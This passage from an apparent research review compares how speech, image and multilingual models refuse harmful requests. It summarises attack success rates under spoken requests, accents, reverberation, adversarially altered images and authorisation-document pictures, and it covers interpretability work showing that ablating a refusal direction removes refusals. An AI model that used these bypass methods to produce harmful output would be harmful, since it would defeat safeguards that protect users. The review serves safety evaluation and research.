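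Refusal rates in each language would help to choose between these explanations. The raters marked every flat refusal, but Ford and colleagues do not report the rates by model and language, and they list this as an open question. If Spanish role-play failed because the models refused more often, they must have detected the attack at least as well in Spanish as in English. If they refused no more often but wrote milder answers, the cause would more likely be weaker persuasion, a general change in how they write in Spanish, or more lenient raters. Harmless role-play would be a useful control, because if a model also played innocent characters less fully in Spanish, the difference would be in helpfulness rather than safety.

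## How do spoken requests compare with written ones?

Tests of plainly harmful English requests have mostly found that models refuse them about as often when spoken as when written. But there are large exceptions for particular models, other languages and requests to reveal private information. Only a few studies compare spoken and written requests, and none does so in a language with little training text.

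### Two designs for speech systems

One design for handling spoken requests transcribes the recording and passes the transcript to an ordinary text model. The other encodes the sound directly, as Qwen3.5-Omni does, so the language model receives audio vectors instead of words. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) points out that direct encoding allows faster responses and keeps information that a transcript loses, such as tone.

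Refusals learned from text should carry over easily to systems that transcribe speech first. The text model receives the same tokens as it would from a typed request, except for differences caused by transcription errors, punctuation and hesitations. Refusals may not carry over to systems that encode the audio directly, even when the recording is perfect.

Refusals carry over to directly encoded speech much better in some models than in others. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent 246 harmful English requests to 12 models, both as text and in a synthetic voice. The attack success rate rose from 9.6% for text to 58.9% for speech on LLaMA-Omni, but only from 6.9% to 7.3% on Qwen2-Audio. Both models use an encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, so direct encoding doesn't always weaken refusals. LLaMA-Omni's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests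 were much the same when the requests were spoken, but clearly separate when they were typed. Qwen2-Audio's were separate in both cases.

Peng and colleagues favour a variant of direct encoding that turns sound into tokens from a fixed set, much as written words are. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, which had success rates of 18.7% for text and 19.5% for speech. But elsewhere they give 26.4% for what appears to be the same speech test, which would make the gap almost 8 points. The other two models with sound tokens had clearly higher rates for text than for speech, probably because they handled speech poorly.

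None of the 12 models transcribes speech before responding, so this study can't compare that design with models that process audio directly. Researchers could make the comparison with little extra work by transcribing the recordings and sending the transcripts to the same models as text.

### What a voice adds to the words

| Feature | Example | Do ordinary users produce it without meaning to attack? |
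|---|---|---|
| Language | A question in Italian | Yes |
| Accent | English with a Kenyan or Korean accent | Yes |
| Tone | Anger or distress | Yes |
| Speaking style | Slurred or whispered speech, or a switch of language in mid-sentence | Yes |
| Background noise | Traffic, music, an echoing room or other people talking | Yes |
| Computed distortion | Sound that software has altered to mislead the model | Very rarely |

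Some of these features should change the answer even when the words are harmless, but a model can detect something in a voice without using it to decide how to answer. In one test in Wang, Liu and colleagues' *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a child asks how to use a power drill. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified children's voices 90.0% of the time when asked directly, but it took the speaker's age into account in only 0.5% of its answers to such requests. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 39.5% of its answers, and in 85.0% when the researchers added a written note that the speaker was a child.

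### The same requests typed and spoken

The widest comparison across languages comes from Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*. They translated 520 harmful English instructions into five languages by machine and had synthetic voices read them aloud. They tested five open models: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Ultravox. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard 3, decided which answers were unsafe, with these average success rates:

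| Language | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| French | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Spanish | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| German | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| Italian | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Portuguese | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Average | 3.9% | 6.2% |

Across all six languages, audio attacks succeed 1.6 times as often as text attacks, and German accounts for more than half of the gap. The abstract gives a ratio of 3.1 for multilingual audio attacks, but that figure is for German alone. The difference in English is about two requests per model, which could easily be chance.

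Speech raised the rate of unsafe answers by almost 9 percentage points more in German than in English, where it made no real difference. All five models gave more unsafe answers to spoken German than to typed German. The translations can't explain this, because they were the same for typed and spoken requests. The voices might, because Roh and colleagues used only two for each language or regional variety, and an unusual pair of German voices would have affected every model.

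In English, one model can account for most of the apparent difference between speech and text. In *JALMBench*, the average attack success rate was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech, but without LLaMA-Omni the averages would be about 17.7% and 18.1%. Some of the remaining models were less safe in speech and others in text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found a similar split on a smaller scale, with Phi-4 giving somewhat more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text.

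More recent models mostly still refuse explicitly harmful requests when they are spoken. *VoxSafeBench* tests explicit harm with 8,708 items in English and Chinese, and presents each request as text, as clean speech and as speech with varied voices and backgrounds. Without a jailbreak, the open models (Kimi-Audio and versions of MiMo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni) and GPT-4o-Audio refused over 91% of these requests, and switching to speech made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech (92.1% for clean audio, compared with 82.5% for English text).

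The results differed when Wang and colleagues gave the models passwords, account numbers and other private information, then asked the models to repeat, format or save it. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed 23.9% of this information when the request was typed and 77.7% when it was spoken clearly. The three open model families disclosed slightly less when the request was spoken than when it was typed.

Speech also raised the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro disclosed sensitive personal facts, such as someone's health, by much more in Chinese than in English. With varied voices, the model disclosed these facts in 22.3% of English cases and 68.0% of Chinese ones. The typed rate for both languages together was only 8.0%, so with equal numbers of items in each language, neither language's typed rate can have been above 16%. Speech therefore added at least 52 points in Chinese and at most about 22 in English, a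 difference of roughly 30 points or more. The Chinese and English items differ, but each item was both spoken and typed, so different items are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Poor comprehension is also an unlikely cause, because the model recognised 72.5% of the spoken Chinese items as private when asked.

### Human voices in five languages

*RedVox* uses recordings of real people in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Fifty-two researchers contributed, and the published results cover the 26 who agreed to release their recordings. Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models in 2026, using GPT-5.5 to label each answer as safe, controversial, unsafe or safe by accident. Speech was the riskiest condition overall, with 10% to 44% of answers unsafe or controversial, depending on the model.

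However, the speech condition splits the request between speech and text. A participant reads a harmful statement aloud and types a follow-up question, such as whether the statement is true. In the text condition, both are typed. This split could weaken refusals even if a fully spoken request would not. The researchers chose this design because models often misunderstand instructions that come only as speech.

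The mere presence of audio also seems to matter. Adding silence or background noise to a typed request made harmful answers more common in most of the open models, by up to about 20 points in Mistral's Voxtral. This also complicates the comparison between speech and text in *JALMBench*, because several of its models require audio, so their "text" condition included a second of silence.

Different requests and scoring rules probably explain much of the conflict between *RedVox* and *VoxSafeBench*. About a third of the *RedVox* entries concern stereotypes, and models rarely refuse such requests outright. The 10–44% range in *RedVox* also includes borderline answers, whereas *VoxSafeBench* measures how often models refuse explicitly harmful requests.

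Across all conditions in *RedVox*, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Voxtral's rate was 14% in English and 28% in Spanish and French, while Phi-4-Multimodal's was 12% in English and 26% in Spanish. These figures mostly reflect typed requests, because in about three-quarters of the entries the harmful words are typed and the audio contains only silence or noise. The requests are also not fully matched across languages. English began with twice as many as the others, and the released set depends on which participants gave consent. The gap between English and the other languages appears in nearly every model, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

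### Accents and synthetic voices

Roh and colleagues found that accent made a large difference only when the synthetic voice was designed for a language other than English. Voices designed for Australian, Kenyan, Nigerian and other varieties of English had an average success rate of 2.5%, about the same as American English. Voices designed for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, averaged 11.4% when they read English. A Japanese synthetic voice may garble English words in ways that a Japanese person would not, and the published recognition errors don't cover these voices, so the 11.4% is weak evidence about people with foreign accents.

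In *JALMBench*, the average rate differed little between accents: 22.1% for both American and British English, 23.8% for Australian and 24.5% for Indian. Individual models' rates differed more. A British accent lowered SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1%, while all three non-American accents raised Spirit LM's from 27.2% to about 40%.

*RedVox* compared five native English speakers with 13 non-native ones, using the full set of recordings. The difference between the two groups was negligible or not statistically significant for five of the eight models. It was largest for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, mainly because the model misunderstood non-native speakers more often and gave them harmless, irrelevant answers.

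Synthetic voices otherwise seem to be a reasonable substitute for human ones. Six people recorded some of the *JALMBench* requests, and the average success rate was 21.5%, close to the synthetic result. In *VoxSafeBench*, replacing synthetic voices with human recordings changed the average results on four tests of tone, background and privacy by at most about 3 points.

### What recognition errors can explain

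Wang and colleagues discarded every synthetic recording in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong, so their results reflect alignment more than speech recognition. But the filter removed 9.2% of the African English recordings and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, compared with at most 5.3% for any variety of Chinese. The results therefore leave out some recognition errors that real users with those accents may encounter.

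*RedVox* labels harmless answers to misunderstood requests "safe by accident". GPT-realtime-2 had the most, at 9.9% of its answers overall and 16% in German. If the misunderstood requests were typical, these answers make the model look only slightly safer than it is. About 1% of all its answers were unsafe, and leaving out the accidentally safe ones raises that to 1.1%.

In *JALMBench*, Peng and colleagues found lower success rates when synthetic voices spoke languages other than English, whereas Roh and colleagues found higher ones. Misunderstanding may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues attribute their drop to limited training in those languages, which would make it safety-by-failure, since the models would be safer only because they understood less. Their English success rate was also about ten times that of Roh and colleagues, which left more room for a drop. *GlobeAudio* (Tan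 and Zhang, 2026), which tested models on 5,637 multiple-choice questions in six languages, also found that they understood natural recordings less well in low-resource languages.

*SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models on speech that switches between languages and found that some of the models best at understanding speech were also among the easiest to jailbreak. It concludes that poor comprehension does not explain the weakness. That is reasonable for the strong models, but weaker models may have looked safe because they did not understand the request, which would produce the same pattern.

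Simulated distortion can increase both recognition errors and harmful answers. When Roh and colleagues added one kind of simulated reverberation, the average attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 33.6%. It was 17.6% in English and 41.6% in German. Whisper got about 26% of the words wrong in these recordings. Two harsher kinds of reverberation raised the word error rate to 65% and 71%, but attacks succeeded only 28 to 30% of the time. Moderate distortion may make the model less likely to refuse a request while preserving enough of its meaning for the model to answer, and further distortion may destroy that meaning.

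I would treat these figures with caution. I find it hard to see how a model could so often give useful help with harmful requests when a good speech recogniser misses two-thirds of the words. Roh and colleagues checked their judge by hand on recordings with a mild echo, not on the reverberant ones. Some of the published numbers also look wrong. Four of the five models have the same rates, to two decimal places, for whispered Spanish as for one kind of reverberation.

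Other high success rates for audio attacks don't measure the effect of sound alone. The strongest attack in *JALMBench* had an average success rate of 96.2%, but it used another language model to rewrite the request before a synthetic voice read it aloud. Another attack reached 54.2% by trying up to 600 altered copies of each recording.

### What developers report

Savoldi and colleagues searched the technical reports and other release documents of 38 speech models for terms such as "safety", "jailbreak" and "red teaming". Only 11 of the releases described safety tests and named the languages covered, and only three of those went beyond English:

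- SeaLLMs-Audio, in English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese.
- Raon Speech, in English and Korean.
- Phi-4-Multimodal, in eight languages, using test data that Microsoft has not released.

Three more releases mentioned safety tests without naming the languages. For Gemini 3, the survey lists tests with text and images but none with speech. These counts leave out any tests that companies ran but didn't publish. Models with more documentation were not always safer. Phi-4-Multimodal had the broadest reported language coverage, but 16% of its answers in *RedVox* were unsafe, the second-highest rate of the eight models.

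### The missing combinations

The evidence is weaker than the number of audio files suggests, because many recordings come from the same request. *JALMBench* has 245,355 recordings made from 246 harmful requests, and its typed requests are only in English. Roh and colleagues made 102,720 recordings from 520 requests. By comparison, the image benchmark *Lingua-SafetyBench* has thousands of different items in each of its languages.

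Speech tests also leave out the languages in which images made the most difference:

| Languages | Same requests as text and in images | Same requests as text and speech |
|---|---|---|
| English, German, French, Spanish | Derner and Batistič | Roh and colleagues |
| Czech, Slovenian, Valencian | Derner and Batistič | None |
| Bengali, Hindi, Urdu | Malik and colleagues | None |
| Yoruba, isiZulu, Hausa | None | None |

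*AudioGuard* (2026) introduces a set of more than 10,000 labelled audio clips in 17 languages. These clips could help fill the gaps left by the studies described so far if researchers also tested the same requests as text.

None of these studies compares fully spoken requests in human voices with the same requests as text in any language but English, not even in other European languages. None tests the same request typed, printed in an image and spoken in several languages. *RedVox* also contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure false refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that instructions emphasising safety generally made audio models refuse more harmless requests, so a high refusal rate in speech may partly reflect the developer's instructions.

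Human recordings are scarce partly because few people want their voice attached to a harmful request. In a survey of the *RedVox* participants, 61.5% said they were uncomfortable releasing such recordings, and about half of the contributors withheld theirs. Nearly half of those surveyed wanted technology that disguises their voices, but disguising a voice could alter the accent and tone that researchers want to study.

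## At which step does alignment fail?

To turn down a harmful request, a model has to understand it, recognise that it is harmful, and refuse. A failure at each step leaves different traces:

| The model fails to | Typical answers | Further signs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | Off-topic, repetitive or invented | Few harmful answers but also few refusals |
| Recognise the harm | Fluent and harmful | The model can repeat the request correctly, but represents it internally much like a harmless one |
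| Refuse | Fluent and harmful | The model can identify the harm, yet helps anyway |

The evidence suggests that alignment fails at different steps in different models. Some open models seem safe in languages such as Bengali mainly because they don't understand the request. In models with better language skills, refusal seems to work much the same way across languages, and the failure comes earlier, when the model has to connect a request it understands with a refusal.

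### How equal success rates hide different failures

Let $u$ be the probability that a model understands a request, $r$ the probability that it recognises the harm in a request it has understood, and $f$ the probability that it refuses a request it has recognised as harmful. If the model helps with everything else it understands, then

$$\text{harmful} = u(1-rf), \qquad \text{refused} = urf, \qquad \text{confused} = 1-u$$

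Take two invented languages:

| | Language A | Language B | Language B, once the model reads it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests understood ($u$) | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Refused, of those understood ($rf$) | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| **Harmful answers** | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **Refusals** | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| **Confused answers** | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Attacks succeed 10% of the time in both languages, but the model refuses in A and mostly misunderstands the prompts in B. If it learned to understand B without learning to refuse more often, the attack success rate in B would rise to 50%.

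Refusal rates can reveal an alignment failure, but they cannot show whether the model failed to recognise harm or recognised it and failed to refuse. They depend only on the product $rf$, where $r$ is the share of harmful requests the model recognises and $f$ is the share of those it refuses. A model that recognises half of the harmful requests and refuses all of those has the same refusal rate as one that recognises them all and refuses half.

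*The Language Barrier* distinguished confusion from harm as early as January 2024 by counting irrelevant answers separately. Its "harmful rate" is the percentage of the remaining answers that were harmful. For GPT-4, this rate was 26% in Armenian and 28% in Kamba, a language of Kenya, but 18% of all answers were irrelevant in Armenian and 35% in Kamba. Harmful answers therefore made up 21% of all answers in Armenian and 18% in Kamba. Kamba looks slightly safer by that measure, although GPT-4 refused only 47% of requests in Kamba, compared with 61% in Armenian.

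### Failures of understanding

Malik and colleagues provide the most complete evidence of failures of understanding. They prepared the 1,680 harmful questions of MM-SafetyBench in 12 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. They compared three open models trained on their languages in different ways.

PALO and PARROT gained most of their multilingual ability as vision-language models late in training, from image instructions in ten languages for PALO and six for PARROT. PALO's language model, Llama 2 7B, was trained mainly on English, while PARROT's, Qwen 1.5 7B, was strongest in English and Chinese. Qwen3-VL builds on a strongly multilingual language model and was trained on multilingual image data at several stages.

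| | PALO | PARROT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, typed, well-covered languages | 24–33% | 24–33% | 3% (English) |
| Unsafe, typed, weaker languages | 4% (Urdu), 6% (Bengali) | 11% (Turkish) | 13% (Hindi), 16% (Bengali) |
| Unsafe, English words in an image | Up to 35% | Up to 39% | 5–16% across languages |
| Unsafe, non-English scripts in an image | 0–4% (Bengali, Hindi, Urdu) | Near zero | 5–16% across languages |
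| Refused, non-English scripts in an image | Near zero | Near zero | 4–21% across languages |

PALO and PARROT had low unsafe rates in their weaker languages because they failed to answer coherently (safety-by-failure). They rarely refused in those languages. Instead, PALO repeated itself, went off topic or described scenes that were not in the picture, which was plain black for typed requests. The judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, had instructions to count gibberish as safe.

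Qwen3-VL shows the reverse pattern, as we would expect from the invented Language B, because a model that can read Bengali can also act on a harmful request in Bengali. However, this compares different models rather than one model before and after it learned a language. Qwen3-VL's safety training may also differ from PALO's.

Malik and colleagues go further and argue that Qwen3-VL reads harmful words in images in several scripts and actively refuses them. The evidence for this is thinner. With typographic images, Qwen3-VL gave at most 16% unsafe answers and refused at most 21% of requests, so at least 63% of its answers in every condition were neither unsafe nor refusals. Some of these may have been sensible warnings, and others misreadings or descriptions of the image. The refusals show that it sometimes understood the words, but the lowest refusal rate in any condition was 4%, which hardly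 shows that it usually did.

PALO and PARROT may have read more of the image than their near-zero unsafe rates suggest, but misunderstood the typed instruction to follow the printed words. In the mixed-language condition, an English typed prompt raised the unsafe rate in several languages. If the models could not read the printed words at all, a clearer prompt should not have helped them give harmful answers to those words.

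Misunderstanding explains much less in other models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, which could evidently read many of the Slovenian images. It also explains little of the average difference between typed and printed instructions in *MMJailBench*.

### Images that disrupt every language

Malik and colleagues also tested whether an image altered to mislead a model in one language would mislead it in others. They took 500 photographs from each of two captioning datasets and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 3%. They chose changes that made the correct caption in one language as unlikely as possible, then asked PALO and PARROT for captions in other languages.

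Altering images to worsen captions in one language worsened them in every language. For example, images altered to target Bengali captions also worsened captions in English and French. Malik and colleagues conclude that the languages share a multimodal representation, and that the weakness lies in that representation, not in how the model writes each language.

The result is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it appears. In PALO, the image encoder and the connector process the image without using the typed prompt. An image that causes the encoder to encode the wrong scene would therefore spoil the captions even if the language model represented each language entirely separately. PARROT is a slightly better test because its connector uses the prompt, although its encoder does not.

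The strength of the effect depended on the language. Images altered against English damaged English captions the most, followed by images altered against Chinese and then those altered against lower-resource languages. This could mean that the model represents some languages more similarly than others, or that the search for damaging pixels gets less useful signal from a model with poor Bengali.

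None of this directly concerns refusals. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues optimised images to produce abusive text, and PALO wrote unsafe text in Bengali and Urdu. An inability to write these languages therefore cannot fully explain its low unsafe rates for plain requests. The test does not show whether jailbreaks transfer between languages, because they optimised and tested each image in the same language.

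### One refusal direction for many languages

To separate recognising harm from refusing, researchers look at a model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer while processing a request. They average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $\mathbf{r}$, is called the refusal direction. If a model stops refusing when researchers remove this component from its activations, and refuses more when they add it, then the direction helps cause refusals rather than just correlating with them.

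Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this on typed requests in 14 languages. Removing the direction calculated from English requests sharply reduced refusals in the other languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai had a similar effect on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, typically raising compliance to around 90% or more. This suggests that the languages share a way of refusing, since removing the German direction should otherwise have left Korean refusals largely intact.

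Since the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why the models refuse less in some languages. The 2025 study proposes that they separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so that harmful ones trigger refusal less strongly. It measures the separation with the silhouette score. For each request, this compares the average distance $a$ to its own group with the average distance $b$ to the other group:

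$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average score is near 1 for two distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language | Harmful requests it complied with | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has both the clearest separation and the lowest compliance, but the other four languages don't fit the explanation that clearer separation lowers compliance. Yoruba has a higher separation score than German, although the model complied over 20 times as often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba requests form a compact group in the wrong place, which raises the score. If so, the score is a poor predictor of compliance.

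A more direct test supports the explanation better. The researchers calculated the average difference between harmful requests that the model complied with and those it refused. Adding this difference to refused requests made a model comply with 20 to 70% of them, while subtracting it from successful requests made the model refuse nearly all of them. Successful requests therefore seem to fall short of whatever triggers a refusal.

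### Languages that the model hardly ever refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik:

| Language | Not refused | Silhouette score | Not refused after removing the English direction | Not refused after adding it |
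|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.36 | 99.8% | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 | 99.1% | 43% |

In this model, poor separation does go with fewer refusals. Adding the English direction also made the model refuse more than half of the Bashkir and Tajik requests. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, but the requests rarely trigger a refusal by themselves. (Adding the direction pushes a model towards refusing whatever the request, so this does not show that it recognised the harm.)

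Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik worked badly. Removing the Bashkir direction left the English rate almost unchanged at 5.9% and actually lowered the Bashkir rate from 87.9% to 72.2%. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and holds for languages in which the model already refuses fairly well. This is a fair correction to the broader claim, but it does not imply a separate mechanism for Bashkir. When a model hardly ever refuses in a language, the difference between harmful and harmless requests contains little refusal from which to calculate a direction.

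It is also unclear how much these results reflect recognition. Ivanova counts every answer other than a refusal as compliance, so the 92% for Tajik could include many confused answers. For Belarusian, the study also reports successful attacks. After the English direction was removed, 99% of answers were not refusals, but 91% were successful attacks. Poor translation might also make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, and was least confident about Bashkir.

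### From meaning to refusal

*LASA* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) looks for the layers where a model groups requests by meaning rather than by language. The study takes the same requests in several languages and calculates two silhouette scores at every layer, one for grouping by language and one for grouping by meaning. In the early and late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, requests in the same language lie close together. In the middle layers, a Swahili question about bombs lies closer to its English translation than to other Swahili questions.

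They then trained a small classifier on those middle layers to detect harmful requests, using only English, Chinese and Korean examples. It also worked in Swahili, and did so better in Qwen models that scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili. A curve with three adjustable constants fitted the results for the Qwen2.5 family almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.988$), but such a curve can easily fit a small number of models.

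These results suggest that recognition depends on understanding, but that a model can understand a request and still not refuse it. Its middle layers can contain information about harm that it does not use. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar gap with spoken Chinese in *VoxSafeBench*. If its recognition and disclosure rates cover the same items, it could recognise at least 40% of them as private but disclosed them anyway. However, identifying a private fact when asked is different from noticing it while carrying out another request.

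### What a picture changes inside the model

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested two early vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B, on requests that included a picture and on versions in which a caption replaced the picture. A simple classifier applied to the models' middle layers could tell safe from unsafe requests about 90% of the time with captions, but only about 65% with pictures.

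Images also shifted the models' activations towards those produced by harmless text. A classifier trained on the caption versions labelled about 70% of the unsafe picture requests as safe. The shift was larger for requests that got harmful answers, and correcting for it made the models safer. The shift is therefore a likely cause of the harmful answers, not just a sign that the input contained an image.

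Captions put a picture's content into words, though, which may have made it easier for the models to process. If so, the 65% partly reflects weak vision. Newer models also behave differently.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models from the Qwen, InternVL, Gemma and GLM families in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* On average, the models refused 93% of typed harmful requests without an image and 91% with a harmful image. Refusal rates fell most in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from 91% to 77%, and GLM-4.1V, from 79% to 68%. The other models' rates barely changed or rose.

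The models differed more when the typed prompt was neutral and asked only for the steps of the activity in the image. On average, they refused 88% of the time when the image contained harmful words and 65% when it contained a harmful picture. GLM-4.1V refused 62% of the time with words and 10% with pictures. At least in English, harmful words in an image therefore trigger refusals in these models nearly as reliably as typed words do, and more reliably than harmful pictures do.

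Some of the difference may come from the test. Li and colleagues kept only requests that models consistently refused as text, which gave text an advantage in the comparison. A picture may also show an activity whose steps are harmless to list.

### The neurons behind a refusal

The same study searched for "safety neurons", individual channels in the language model whose activity helps cause refusals. The researchers replaced the activity of one candidate at a time with its average on harmless requests, and kept the neurons for which this lowered the chance of refusal much more than it did for randomly chosen ones. They ran the search three times, silencing the neurons already found before each new search, because other neurons can take over when one stops working.

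They found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model using text, but at most nine using harmful pictures. Silencing the text neurons cut refusals of direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures with the neutral prompt by 20 points. Refusals of harmful pictures therefore seem to rely partly on the same mechanism as refusals of text, though pictures trigger it less reliably. Silencing the picture neurons had no consistent effect and sometimes made the model refuse more.

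Li and colleagues argue that safety for text is concentrated in about five directions at a layer, while safety for images is spread over at least 50. The evidence about text is hard to interpret because the effect levels off early but is small throughout. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. The refusal-direction study found a far larger effect from removing a single direction, which may be because it removed that direction from every layer instead of one.

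Silencing a neuron can also change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. In some of the ten models, stock phrases such as "I cannot" became much rarer, while another model still classified most of the answers as refusals. A neuron that produces the words "I cannot" belongs to the last step, and finding it reveals little about how the model recognises harm.

### Pictures that make a request look legitimate

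In *MMJailBench*, Wang and colleagues compared activations in one model, Gemma 3 12B, when the same harmful requests appeared beside an authorisation document and beside a picture of danger. The two sets of activations diverged in the later layers, most sharply at layer 42. The difference had a consistent direction, which also appeared in requests not used to calculate it and in all nine domains of harm. At layer 42, the model's attention to the harmful words and to the image was also lower when the image was a document.

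This would fit the model failing to recognise a harmful request because the document makes it look legitimate. But any two kinds of picture should produce different activations, and the researchers chose requests for which authorisation documents mattered a great deal. The finding suggests a cause but does not establish it, because they did not test whether removing the difference would restore refusals, or compare the difference with the refusal direction.

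### Pre-training or later safety training?

*The Language Barrier* asked whether weak refusals in low-resource languages come from pre-training or from the safety training that follows. Its researchers translated the safety data into every language, so that each had the same amount, and trained Llama 2 7B on it. They also tested Meta's own chat version. These are the harmful rates, leaving out irrelevant answers:

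| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

The gap barely existed before safety training and grew because the training helped high-resource languages more. The researchers' own safety data was balanced, so they attributed the gap to pre-training, which had given the model too little knowledge of low-resource languages to learn from the safety examples. Results from the second model, which scored answers for reinforcement learning, support this explanation. That model picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% in low-resource ones, which is no better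 than chance.

Two details weaken the argument. The researchers used machine translation, so the examples in Hausa or Kamba may have been poorly translated as well as harder for the model to read. They also tested a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training. After the same fine-tuning, its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups of languages, so the extra pre-training did not narrow the gap between them.

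Yang and colleagues provide evidence that later training matters too. Before they trained it for safety, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 56% of Swahili requests. Six standard training methods, using examples in English, Chinese and Korean, left the rate between 44% and 57%. When they trained the model to use the harm signal from its middle layers, using the same three languages, the rate fell to 13%. Pre-training had therefore given the model enough Swahili to recognise most of these requests as harmful, but ordinary safety training had not taught it to use that knowledge.

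The two studies are compatible. Pre-training limits how well a model can recognise harm in a language, and later training determines how much of that ability it uses. Llama 2's Hausa was probably too weak for safety examples to help much. Qwen2.5's Swahili was strong enough, but ordinary training made poor use of it.

### What answers alone can show

Anyone who can send requests to a model, including a commercial one, can test whether it understands them by asking it to copy out or translate the words. They can also ask the model whether a request is harmful and compare its answer with how it responds to the request itself. However, asking directly about harm may prompt a judgement that the model would not otherwise make.

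Researchers need access to the model's activations to find out whether it represents the harm while answering, and to test whether changing that representation changes the answer. Ford and colleagues' explanation of the differences between English and Spanish therefore remains an inference, as does Shi and colleagues' explanation of the reversed language pattern in *Lingua-SafetyBench*.

A classifier may find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Removing a direction or silencing neurons gives better evidence of a cause, but it can also damage the model in ways unrelated to safety.

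### Which explanations compete?

A direction from German or Thai controls refusals in other languages. A shared refusal mechanism explains this better than a separate mechanism for each language, at least for languages in which the model refuses reasonably often. For languages such as Tajik, the evidence is compatible with a shared mechanism that requests seldom trigger.

A model may misread some requests in a language and understand others without recognising the harm, so both problems can occur in the same language. If the main problem is understanding, better language skills will at first produce more harmful answers, as in the invented Language B, but if it is recognition, they should produce fewer. The rate of harmful answers could also rise and then fall, as the model first learns to follow requests in the language and later to recognise the harmful ones.

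Failures with images and failures with languages can have different causes. A picture can be hard to interpret, or it can make a correctly interpreted request look legitimate. If an image contains printed words, the model must first read them, but they may then trigger refusals in much the same way as typed text.

None of the internal studies measures the refusal direction for Slovenian words in an image, the combination in which Derner and Batistič found the largest effects. The studies that compare languages use typed text, and those that compare words with pictures use English requests. Researchers could measure it in Qwen2-VL 72B, an open model on which Slovenian requests succeeded far more often as images than as text. They would need to compare the model's activations for the same requests in English and Slovenian, both as typed text and as words in an image. If the model can copy out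 the Slovenian in the image but its activations move less far along the refusal direction than they do for typed Slovenian, the failure lies between reading the words and triggering a refusal. If they move just as far, the failure comes later.

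## Have newer models and targeted fixes closed the gaps?

Newer models often give fewer harmful answers than the ones they replace, but the gaps between languages and between input channels have not closed consistently. A gap can grow even when a model becomes safer in both languages. For example, if the attack success rate falls from 50% to 10% in English and from 55% to 30% in Slovenian, the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 20. A gap can also close because the safer language or channel becomes less safe.

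### Three generations of Qwen models

Alibaba's small open Qwen models became safer overall while their language gap grew. Shi and colleagues ran *Lingua-SafetyBench* on three generations, with these attack success rates:

| | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 53.8% | 46.5% | 31.3% |
| Harm mainly in the text: English and Chinese | 67.8% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| Harm mainly in the text: other eight languages | 70.3% | 56.6% | 35.7% |
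| **Gap in points** | 2.5 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Harm mainly in the image: English and Chinese | 43.6% | 37.8% | 26.4% |
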